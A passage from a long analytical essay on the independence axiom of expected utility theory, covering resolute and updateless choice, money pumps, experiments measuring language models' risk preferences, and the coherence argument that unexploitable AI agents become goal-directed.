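The usual objection is that the agent must act irrationally at the late choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all, but most of the debate concerns two. In one, the agent still prefers the gamble but takes the million anyway, and so acts against its own preference. It adopted the plan because it preferred a sure million to L2, but the alternative is now the gamble by itself, which it prefers to the million.

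Or the agent may have changed its preferences when it adopted the plan, so that it now prefers the million. Gustafsson replies that an agent that has to change its preferences to avoid exploitation concedes that something was wrong with the original ones. Changing preferences is also an option that the original decision tree did not contain, and if its drawbacks are large enough, the agent won't take it.

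Defenders of resolute choice answer that the preference was about the whole policy from the beginning. The author of *On The Independence Axiom* gives this reply to Elliott Thornley, who had raised the dilemma in the comments. The economist Mark Machina had already worked out a version of it. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that a risk the agent has run still counts after it has passed. To rank the options at the late choice, the agent puts each of them back into the original lottery and compares

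0.89 × ($1M) + 0.11 × ($1M) with 0.89 × ($1M) + 0.11 × (gamble).

These are L1 and L2, with scores of 1 and 0.9901, so the agent prefers the million at the late choice, just as it did before the draw. It neither acts against a preference nor changes one. The gamble's score of 1.653 applies only to an agent offered the gamble without an earlier draw.

Gustafsson objects that the 89% branch is a sunk cost by then, and that it is irrational to care about it for its own sake. But this nearly restates the premise that only what lies ahead matters, which resolute choosers reject, so it is unlikely to persuade them. The charge about changed preferences also seems weaker on closer inspection. A sophisticated agent that could turn itself into a resolute one for free would do so to get the sure million. Afterwards it would still choose L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. It would keep the ordering that violates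 independence and only stop reapplying it to whatever part of the tree remains.

A commenter on the essay raised a more practical difficulty, which is that resolute choice requires the agent to fix its strategy at a particular moment. Decision trees have a first node, but most agents have no obvious equivalent. The timing matters because an agent that plans before the draw takes the million, while one with the same ordering that plans just after the draw takes the gamble.

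### Ergodicity economics

*On The Independence Axiom* gives ergodicity economics as a working example of resolute choice. Ole Peters and collaborators developed this approach, in which an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. This means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth when each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, and expected wealth when each bet adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The essay argues that such an agent violates independence, because mixing in a different kind of process can change which of two gambles it prefers.

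Several commenters disagreed. One argued that an expected utility maximizer that values the logarithm of its final wealth would make the same choices, and that its preferences would stay the same while its circumstances changed. The author replied that this agent would still be risk-averse when bets are additive, whereas ergodicity economics prescribes risk neutrality. The commenter answered that the difference disappears over many small bets, and that risk neutrality on large bets can lead to ruin, which is bad for growth. Another commenter thought that the theory violates completeness instead, because no single transformation of wealth suits both kinds of bet. The author proposed using a different transformation for each.

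That answer makes ergodicity economics a poor test of independence. Suppose two processes lead to the same distribution over final wealth and the agent prefers one of them. If outcomes are amounts of wealth, the agent has no ordering over lotteries, which is a more basic failure than violating independence. If the process is part of the outcome, nobody has yet shown a violation. The agent's sticking to its plan doesn't show one either, since expected utility maximizers do that too. Risk-weighted utility is a cleaner example, because it ranks lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes.

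### Possibilities that did not happen

A resolute chooser has to have made a plan, but an updateless agent doesn't, because at any point it asks which policy would have looked best before its observations, even if it never considered the question at the time. Scott Garrabrant's 2022 argument starts from this kind of agent. Every argument for expected utility that Garrabrant knows of assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities once an observation rules them out. Both arguments in the previous section make this assumption, Hammond's through the consistency condition and Gustafsson's through the premise that only what lies ahead matters.

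Garrabrant claims that agents that don't want to change how they make decisions are updateless, and that these arguments therefore give them no reason to obey independence. Such an agent can start with any complete ordering over lotteries, work out which lottery each policy leads to, and follow the policy whose lottery ranks highest. Garrabrant also says that rational agents may have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function but don't have to.

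The standard example of updateless reasoning is Nesov's (2009) *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest and perfectly accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega will never return. Paying now gains nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of $0, so an updateless agent that maximizes expected money pays.

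An agent can pay in this example and still satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, so the example counts against the assumption that only what lies ahead matters, not against independence. Paying can look like a violation because the agent prefers keeping $100 to paying it, yet prefers the policy that includes paying. But independence concerns mixing both options with the same third lottery, and here the other half of the mixture differs, since it is $10,000 if the agent is a payer and nothing if it isn't.

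An agent can also be updateless and refuse to pay. With utility equal to money and r(p) = p², the risk-weighted agent values paying at −100 + 0.25 × 10,100 = 2,425, so it pays. A maximin agent considers only the worst result of each policy, −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it refuses. Updateless agents compare the same lotteries here but can choose differently because they rank them differently.

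The case for paying is harder to dismiss in a symmetric version of the problem than in the original, where many people think the agent should keep its $100 because the $10,000 is already out of reach. In the symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. Agents that take the other outcome into account pay and end up with $9,900 on either toss, while agents that ignore it refuse and get nothing. Any preference ordering that ranks a larger certain sum above a smaller one favors paying here, so the symmetric version supports updatelessness but is not evidence for or against independence.

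In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Wei Dai (2009) gives a case that bears more directly on the axiom. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. If only one vaccine works and you don't know which, pressing C guarantees that one of you is protected, while pressing A or B risks leaving both of you unprotected.

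If the outcomes are "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B", then C is an even mixture of the other two buttons and you strictly prefer it to both, which independence forbids. The violation disappears if the outcomes describe what happens to both people. Dai accepts this but points out that the probability of being the original then no longer affects the calculation, because pressing a given button has the same overall result wherever you are. The example shows only that independence fails for outcomes that leave out part of what the agent cares about.

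In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov extended the point to ordinary uncertainty and suggested treating all of an agent's choices as parts of one global decision. About two months later, Dai wrote up updateless decision theory, drawing on this discussion. Dai still used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, but described this as a "temporary placeholder".

### One choice among complete plans

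Benja Fallenstein argued in 2012 that even an agent that chooses complete plans should satisfy independence. *On The Independence Axiom* calls this argument the most rigorous defence of expected utility on LessWrong. Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner, or "genie", that considers every possible table of instructions, each covering every conceivable situation, and picks one for its owner. Outcomes include everything the owner cares about, and the genie ranks tables only by the probabilities they give to outcomes.

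Fallenstein argues for independence by analogy with evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave it unchanged, you should already think it more likely than you do. The same is said to hold for how attractive an action is. Suppose that Omega will toss a coin, and that a correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega gets called away and sends you a book instead, whatever you bet. Heads is the better bet if the game goes ahead, and your bet makes no difference if it doesn't, so you should bet on heads.

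Betting on heads is obviously right, even without independence. Heads gives the same chance of a bigger prize, so it stochastically dominates tails, and the risk-weighted agent bets on heads too. Independence makes a difference only when neither option dominates the other, as in the Allais tree. There, the argument would be that the agent should plan to gamble because the gamble is better if the choice comes up and makes no difference otherwise. A risk-weighted agent can answer that the gamble's attractiveness depends on the outcome in the other 89% of cases. Probabilities of hypotheses average over the possible results of an experiment, but assuming that the attractiveness of actions averages in the same way means assuming what independence was supposed to establish.

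The essay itself responds that independence is close to trivial for the genie, but that real agents live in time and can't survey all histories from outside. The first point concedes more than it needs to, because a genie could rank its tables by risk-weighted utility and still make a single choice from outside time.

A commenter on the essay defended independence differently, arguing that an updateless agent may seem to violate the axiom in its individual actions but still has a numerical utility function over policies. If this means that the agent can give each policy a number and pick the highest, it is true of any agent that can rank its policies, including the risk-weighted one. If it means that a policy's number is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, it assumes independence. People usually present updateless decision theory with this average, but an agent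 can evaluate policies from the standpoint it had before its observations without using it.

Nesov objects to the question itself, arguing that coherence is a relation between choices in different situations, and an agent that picks one policy for everything makes only one choice. Asking whether that choice is coherent means asking what the agent would have picked if someone had removed most of its options at the last moment, which never happens.

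Suppose a fair coin decides whether the risk-weighted agent faces the Allais choice between L1 and L2 or the one between L3 and L4, and the agent picks a policy for both cases before the toss.

| Policy | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $5M | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L3 | 0.555 | 0 | 0.3080 |
| L2 and L4 | 0.545 | 0.10 | 0.3070 |
| L1 and L4 (the Allais choices) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.3050 |
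| L2 and L3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.3050 |

The agent picks L1 and L3, as an expected utility maximizer would if its utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million were 0, 1 and 1.05, so its whole policy, taken alone, shows no violation of independence. The violation appears only when we compare this policy with what the same agent would choose if it faced just one of the two decisions.

Fallenstein anticipated part of this problem. The owner has to write down the genie's preferences without knowing which options it will have, so the preferences need to cover every case. That is a good reason to want a complete ordering over lotteries, but a risk-weighted ordering also covers every case. Nesov thinks that any decision theory should include some kind of coherence and that updatelessness has no good account of it, so neither view can currently refute the other.

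### Alice, Bob and the coin

Garrabrant's alternative to expected utility goes further than resolute choice requires. It evaluates a lottery by the geometric mean of its expected utilities for several people, or for several competing desires in one person. With two equally weighted people, this gives the same ranking as multiplying their expected utilities.

Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. Moving there for the job would be much better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice. The utilities in the first three rows below are illustrative.

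| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair coin toss between Atlanta and Boston | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Atlanta | 1.6 | 8.2 | 13.12 |
| California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Boston | 1 | 9 | 9 |

If there were no chance of the job, the couple would choose Boston over Atlanta. With that chance, they plan to move to Atlanta if the offer falls through, because the deal already favors Bob. Adding the same chance of California to both options therefore reverses their preference, which violates independence. They also strictly prefer tossing a coin to choosing either city outright.

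An exploiter might wait until the offer falls through and then try to charge Alice and Bob a penny to switch to Boston. They refuse, because they still count the 80% chance that Bob had. Garrabrant adds that if the offer disappeared overnight, before they had compared Atlanta with Boston, they could reason the same way by following the policy they would have chosen. Bob might instead pay Alice to accept Boston, which could leave both better off, but Garrabrant deliberately chose a decision so large that adequate compensation would be hard to arrange.

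The main reply is that the description of each outcome should include the coin toss. Fallenstein asks whether the parent who would rather toss a coin for the car would be equally happy to let the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher decide, if each child were just as likely to win that way. A parent who says no cares about more than who gets the car and with what probability, so "my daughter got the car by a fair toss" and "the teacher picked my daughter" are different outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes much the same reply to Machina's example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. Alice and Bob's outcomes could likewise record whether they tossed a coin and whether Bob had a good chance at the job, and their preferences might then satisfy independence.

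If the outcomes are only the three places, the couple's preference for a coin toss violates both stochastic dominance and independence, as does the same preference in a parent who slightly favours one child. The couple's plan to fall back on Atlanta also violates both, because falling back on Boston would put the city they rank higher in the 20% branch and change nothing else. Any agent violates both if it prefers one sure outcome to another but reverses that preference when the same lottery is mixed into each.

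The risk-weighted agent never picks a stochastically dominated policy, because its score respects stochastic dominance. It can still violate independence while choosing whole policies and avoiding every money pump. A conclusion about AI that needs only stochastic dominance therefore applies to a resolute or updateless agent of this kind, but it need not apply to one that chooses as Alice and Bob do.

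## Do training and competition produce agents that obey independence?

Even if rationality does not require independence, AI systems might end up obeying it. That would happen if developers trained violations away, or if systems without them drove out the rest. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument of this kind, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems whose cognitive abilities roughly match a human's, and it concludes that they will behave as if they maximize expected utility. Bales gives the argument three premises:

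- Exploitability: for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a series of trades can inflict a guaranteed loss on an agent that violates it.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three, but thinks that a weaker argument survives.

### An exploitable agent still needs an exploiter

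Bales's objection to Exploitability concerns continuity, not independence. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of something terrible, which may look foolish but isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales accepts that exploitability arguments exist for the other axioms, but the known money pumps for independence don't work on resolute agents.

The case for Avoidance is that people, market pressure and eventually AI systems themselves will put great effort into making AGI competent, and that exploitability is a kind of incompetence. Bales replies that a violation does no harm until somebody exploits it, which requires knowing the agent's preferences and being able to supply whatever the trades involve. An agent could also stumble into a losing sequence by itself, but this justifies protection only against sequences that are likely to come up. And an exploiter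 can still use fraud or threats against an agent that satisfies every axiom.

Making a system immune to exploitation takes effort that could have gone into making it better at finance, say, and exact expected utility calculations are intractable for an agent that describes the world in enough detail. Company boards can have a comparable flaw, since three directors with transitive preferences can, by majority vote, prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards in highly competitive industries still vote, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

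*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures a related kind of exploitability. The experiment collected 14 forecasts from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for each of 100 stock-days, then searched for combinations of bets that would make money whatever happened. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the total stake and reached 1% on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. These losses come from inconsistent probabilities, not violations of independence, but they suggest that an exploiter who has to pay trading costs may gain little from an exploitable system.

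Training can reduce inconsistency even when developers don't aim for that. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the results of forecasts left less room for bets that exploit inconsistency. Andrews also proposes giving a model made-up investment problems and penalizing choices that no set of probabilities and risk-averse utility function could jointly explain. This would directly train the model to maximize expected utility.

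But a training process that penalizes only the losses could make an agent resolute instead, which would leave its ranking of lotteries alone.

Bales also considers an AGI that trains its own successor. Removing a violation may be bad by the AGI's own preferences, because the successor could then spend resources on outcomes the AGI doesn't prefer. Bales's example involves cyclic preferences, but the point also applies to independence. Suppose the risk-weighted agent builds a successor to face the two-stage Allais tree. A successor that maximizes expected utility with the same utilities will gamble, which the builder values at 0.9901. A resolute successor will take the million, which the builder values at 1. In this tree, the builder therefore has a reason to make its successor resolute but no reason to make it obey independence.

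On Informativeness, Bales points out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, which is the earlier problem of how finely to describe outcomes. This problem matters for selection because a process that rewards profit can push a system toward independence only where outcomes are amounts of profit. Such a process puts no pressure on preferences that never affect profit.

Bales's weaker conclusion is that AGI will be pushed toward approximating an unexploitable agent, especially in situations it often faces where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems right, but the pressure to obey independence in particular is probably weak, because an agent could avoid exploitation just as well by becoming resolute.

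### What competition selects for

Competition might favour expected utility maximizers even if no agent exploits another. Agents that take good risks grow rich and attract investors and imitators, but which risks are good depends on how we measure success.

Suppose an agent starts with $1 and can bet any fraction of its wealth, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The table compares four agents over 100 rounds. The risk-weighted agents use r(p) = p², and the last of them picks one fraction at the start and bets it every round.

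| Agent | Fraction bet | Expected final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, utility equal to wealth | 100% | about $83 million | $0 |
| Expected utility, utility equal to log wealth | 20% | about $50 | about $7.50 |
| Risk-weighted, log wealth, one round at a time | 0% | $1 | $1 |
| Risk-weighted, log wealth, one policy for all rounds | about 14% | about $17 | about $6.40 |

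The first agent obeys every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom and goes bankrupt the first time the coin lands tails. The second bets the fraction that gives the highest long-run growth rate. The risk-weighted agent never bets when it considers one round at a time, because r turns its 60% chance of winning into a weight of 36%. When it chooses one policy for all 100 rounds, it does nearly as well as the second agent, and over 10,000 rounds it would bet about 19%. The weighting matters less in a longer series because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

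Selection for long-run wealth therefore favours a particular way of betting. Only some expected utility maximizers bet that way, and an agent that violates independence can bet in almost the same way. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley reached a similar conclusion about asset markets in 1992. If all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who maximize expected log wealth with correct probabilities end up with nearly all the wealth in the market, and the share held by other expected utility maximizers can shrink to almost nothing.

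In 2006 Blume and Easley found that attitudes to risk no longer affect which traders survive when traders choose how much to save, can trade on every possible event and share a bounded total wealth. Survival then depends on patience and accurate beliefs. When traders can't trade on every event, even accurate beliefs may not be enough to survive. All the traders they studied maximize expected utility, so the result doesn't show whether the market would eliminate a trader who doesn't.

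Different measures of success select different agents. If a million agents bet everything on separate coins, after ten rounds about 6,000 of them have $1,024 each, for a total of about $6.2 million. A million agents that bet 20% would have a total of about $1.5 million. An investor who owns all the agents and cares only about the total should therefore back the ones that bet everything. But if those agents all bet on the same coin, the first tails bankrupts them all.

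Selecting for the highest median can favour violations of independence. A 60% chance of $100 has a median of $100, which beats a sure $50. If each option has a 20% chance of being replaced by nothing, the first becomes a 48% chance of $100, with a median of $0, and the second becomes an 80% chance of $50, with a median of $50. A developer who kept the system with the highest median result would therefore favour the $100 option in the first case and the $50 option in the second, a reversal that independence forbids.

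### How language models score on the axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models for compliance with all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They ran the tests with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. To test independence, they asked each model to choose between two lotteries, mixed the same third lottery into both, and asked again. They scored the fraction of cases in which the preference stayed the same. Thinking models consistently complied more with the axioms.

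The independence test is easier to pass than it sounds. The prompt tells the model to maximize its monetary gain, and the sample question offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option stochastically dominates the second, so a risk-weighted agent would choose it, just as an expected utility maximizer would. Questions like this can expose a confused model but not an agent that violates independence in the way Buchak defends.

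Another experiment in the paper comes closer to doing so. Tak and colleagues estimated how much weight the small model Qwen3-4B gives to each stated probability, which is what r measures in risk-weighted utility. With thinking on and a neutral prompt, the weights were close to the probabilities, as expected utility requires. When the prompt asked the model to act afraid, the weights departed sharply from the probabilities, and even high probabilities received little weight. The prompt was only a few sentences long, but it made a model that had looked like an expected utility maximizer look like the p² agent.

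*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether a model values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. The experiments used 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and 500 outcomes described in words, such as receiving a pet parrot. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers fitted a utility to each outcome from how reliably the model picked it. They fitted utilities to lotteries in the same way and compared each one with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The gap shrank as models got larger, including for lotteries that depended on events with unstated odds, such as elections. For those lotteries, the gap had a correlation of about −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

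This is better evidence for independence than a count of consistent answers, since a model that values each lottery at the average value of its outcomes must obey the axiom. A gap between a lottery's value and that average is harder to interpret, because a model could obey independence and still show one. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from preferences over lotteries, whereas these utilities come from how often a model picks one outcome over another, and the theory doesn't require the two scales to agree.

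Most of these tests use imaginary prizes. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models coding work instead. Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts to write Python code, with $1 for a correct submission and a $1 penalty for a wrong one. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Each model could solve half the tasks. The researchers turned reasoning off so that models couldn't solve the problem before deciding.

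All the models were overconfident, but they behaved consistently given their own estimates, accepting contracts above some threshold of confidence and declining those below it. Barkan and colleagues used these thresholds to calculate a utility function for each model and found that all the models were risk-averse, even though their instructions were to maximize profit.

That calculation assumes expected utility, so it can't test whether the models obey independence. Take a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² whose utility is simply its profit. It accepts a contract if r(p) is above one half, so if the chance of success p is above about 71%, regardless of how much it has already earned. The calculation would treat this agent as an expected utility maximizer for whom each extra dollar is worth about 41% as much as the one before. Its measured risk aversion would be the same at every level of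 wealth. The researchers found roughly that pattern in most models, except after larger losses.

### Newer models and expected value

Models trained to reason tend to choose the gamble with the highest average payoff. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three base pairs of gambles in many different wordings. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected money. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5, and the order of the options easily swayed their choices. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of this difference.

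*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found the same tendency in newer systems. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models chose a gamble over a sure option in 94.3–99.9% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and in 0.2–10.0% when it had the lower. Prospect theory still gave the best fit for 8 of the 9 models in the study, partly because those models preferred the sure option when the expected values were equal. That preference alone doesn't violate independence, since a slightly risk-averse utility function predicts it too.

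Earlier results are less favourable to expected utility. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT-4 generation on classic psychology questions and found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be partly responsible. If so, whether models approach expected utility depends on how developers train them and is hard to predict from their general capability.

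An agent can also score well while distorting probabilities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, had five language models and 120 people bet on which of two colours of box hid a coin. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to a strategy that maximizes expected utility. But in the statistical models fitted to their choices, all five language models distorted the probabilities more than the people did.

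Some models fail a more basic requirement than independence. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, in which a $2 prize doubles each time a coin lands tails and is paid out at the first heads. The game's expected value is infinite. At the higher of two randomness settings, 26 models gave finite bids, with a median of $10. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models bid about its expected value of $21, even though the full game never pays less than the limited one.

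The original game stochastically dominates the shortened one, because it pays the same or more however the coin lands. Given those numbers, at least eleven models must have offered more for the shortened game. These models probably calculate the average when it is finite and fall back on a sensible-sounding number when it isn't. A model that does this doesn't have a single ordering over lotteries that independence could constrain.

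### What a sharper test would need

Allais's two pairs of lotteries are the standard "common-consequence" test, in which the lotteries in each pair share an 89% chance of the same result. A model that maximizes expected money passes by taking L2 and L4. Passing shows that the model obeys independence in these two choices, but not how it would rank outcomes whose value isn't a sum of money. The paradox is also probably in models' training data, which is why Ge and colleagues avoided exact copies of classic questions.

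The "common-ratio" test instead scales down the chances of winning in both options by the same factor. For example, the earlier choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000 becomes a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) shows that the usual version of this test is biased against expected utility when choices are partly random, as language models' choices often are.

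Suppose an expected utility maximizer with some random error picks the sure 3,000 on 73% of trials. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so under a standard model of random choice the agent picks the 25% chance of 3,000 only 56% of the time. It then shows the Allais pattern (the sure 3,000, then the chance of 4,000) on about 32% of trials and the opposite pattern on about 15%. An experimenter who compared the two figures would mistake random error for a systematic violation of independence.

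A genuine Allais pattern doesn't show which axiom has failed, either. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi kept independence and explained the pattern by allowing some options to be incomparable. To tell the two explanations apart, a test would need to offer "these options can't be compared" as an answer, which forced-choice prompts don't do.

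Two other kinds of test are easy to mistake for tests of independence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that "independence of irrelevant alternatives" is the axiom that models satisfy least well. That axiom says that adding an option to a menu should not change the preference between the existing options, whereas the independence axiom is about mixing lotteries. Andrews describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency in dividing budgets. A perfect score means that the choices fit some utility function, and a risk-weighted agent's choices can do that too.

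Even a well-designed questionnaire is weak evidence about how an agent will behave over months of work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt and model version, and recommends using them as diagnostics, not as evidence of a stable utility function. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model may fail because of the question's wording even if it has the underlying ability. A prompt that lists every payoff and probability also encourages the model to calculate an answer, whereas an agent running a business has to decide what the options are and what it wants from them.

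A better test would put the two-stage Allais tree inside a long task and replace dollars with something the agent needs, such as computing time. An agent that gave up some of it to remove its own later option to gamble would behave like the sophisticated risk-weighted chooser. An agent that took the safe option without giving any up might be resolute, or it might obey independence and dislike the gamble. Offering it the same gamble on another occasion, with no earlier draw, would help distinguish these explanations, since only the resolute agent should then accept.

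## Does being unexploitable make an agent goal-directed?

Writers on AI risk often begin with the claim that capable agents won't let themselves be exploited and end with the claim that such agents will pursue goals in the world. This is known as the coherence argument. Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, and Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a longer one. In steps, the argument runs:

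1. An agent that doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
2. Highly capable AI systems won't follow dominated strategies, or at least not in ways that people could notice.
3. So these systems will look to us like expected utility maximizers.
4. Expected utility maximizers pursue goals in the world.
5. So highly capable AI systems will pursue goals in the world.

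A dominated strategy does worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Bales's doubts about whether AI systems will avoid exploitation apply to premise 2. That leaves premises 1 and 4.

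### What the theorems assume

In 2023 Elliott Thornley argued that premise 1 is false, because none of the theorems people cite for it supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, like similar ones by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms fit the expected utility formula, but it doesn't concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can lose for certain if its betting prices break the rules of probability. But they constrain only the agent's beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs follow those rules can still have any preferences.

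Yudkowsky partly concedes this. In a footnote, he calls his examples "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". His example for independence is a money pump with two fees, which works only on a naive chooser. For the real proof, he points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

That theorem does concern dominated strategies. Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has illness A or illness B. Treatment A does no harm if the illness is A but causes a loss of 10 if it is B, and treatment B does the reverse. Treatment C causes a loss of 6 either way.

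| Policy | Loss if illness A | Loss if illness B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment B | 10 | 0 |
| Treatment C | 6 | 6 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss does better than C whichever illness the patient has, so it dominates C. C also isn't the best choice under any probabilities for the two illnesses. If illness A has probability q, treatment A has an expected loss of 10(1−q) and treatment B has an expected loss of 10q, and one of these is always 5 or less. Wald's theorem generalizes this link. Roughly, a policy is undominated if and only if it has the lowest expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the unknown states.

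The theorem can't establish independence, because using 5s in the last row already assumes it. The coin toss leads to a loss of 0 or 10, and counting that as a loss of 5 means valuing a lottery at the average of its results. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² treats an even chance of losing 0 or 10 as equivalent to a sure loss of 7.5, so it prefers treatment C and has no reason to think that the coin toss dominates it. The toss doesn't stochastically dominate C either, because it has a better chance of no loss but a worse chance of avoiding a loss of 10.

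The theorem fails if the coin toss is left out, because neither A nor B then dominates C, but still no probabilities make C best. Wald's result shows how an agent that already averages over known chances should treat unknown states. It also assumes a complete ranking, without which the agent would have no numerical losses to compare.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley that every theorem has assumptions and that plain-English summaries usually leave some out. On Shah's reading, the complete class theorem supports premise 1 for agents with complete and transitive preferences, and Thornley agreed. But the doctor's case shows that even this restricted version needs independence for known chances. John Wentworth, who is more sympathetic to the coherence argument, granted in 2024 that none of the classic theorems proves that powerful agents maximize expected utility in any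 nontrivial sense. Wentworth also knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, as any real system would be.

A different problem is that expected utility doesn't always rule out dominated choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* and *Savage Without Monotonicity*, both from 2026, examine this in Savage's version of the theory, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. His version allows each of infinitely many events to have probability zero even though one of them is certain to happen. Suppose a process picks a positive whole number n in this way, and an improved prize is worth 1/n more than the original when n comes up. The improved prize is always better, but the chance that n is at most 1,000 is zero, so the expected gain is below 1/1,000. The same reasoning works with any larger number in place of 1,000, so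 the expected gain is zero and the agent would be willing to swap the better prize for the worse one.

This can't happen with finitely many outcomes, so it does little to help an agent that violates independence in ordinary decisions. But it does weaken the claim that avoiding dominated strategies is the same as maximizing expected utility.

### Agents that can't compare everything

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

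The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A⁻ the egg alone and B the album. The agent starts with A. It may swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then swap B for A⁻, since it doesn't prefer B to A⁻, and end up a dollar poorer than if it had kept A.

A sophisticated agent has no better move in the pump for independence, but in this one the agent could have refused either swap without going against its preferences. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps B after giving up A for it, because the second swap would leave it with something worse than A.

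This rule never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses. Suppose it has turned down A and now faces some further options. At least one of them must be not worse than A, or the agent would have kept A. The rule excludes only options worse than A. If the agent preferred an excluded option to a remaining one, by transitivity the remaining one would also be worse than A, and the rule would have excluded it too.

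Thornley's rule makes the agent's choice depend on an option it can no longer have, so it conflicts with Gustafsson's premise that only what lies ahead matters. Resolute choosers also reject this premise, but critics can accuse them of acting against their current preferences. This criticism doesn't apply to an agent with a preferential gap, because it has no preference between the options to override.

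Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also rely on completeness, though for independence this is true only of the strong version.

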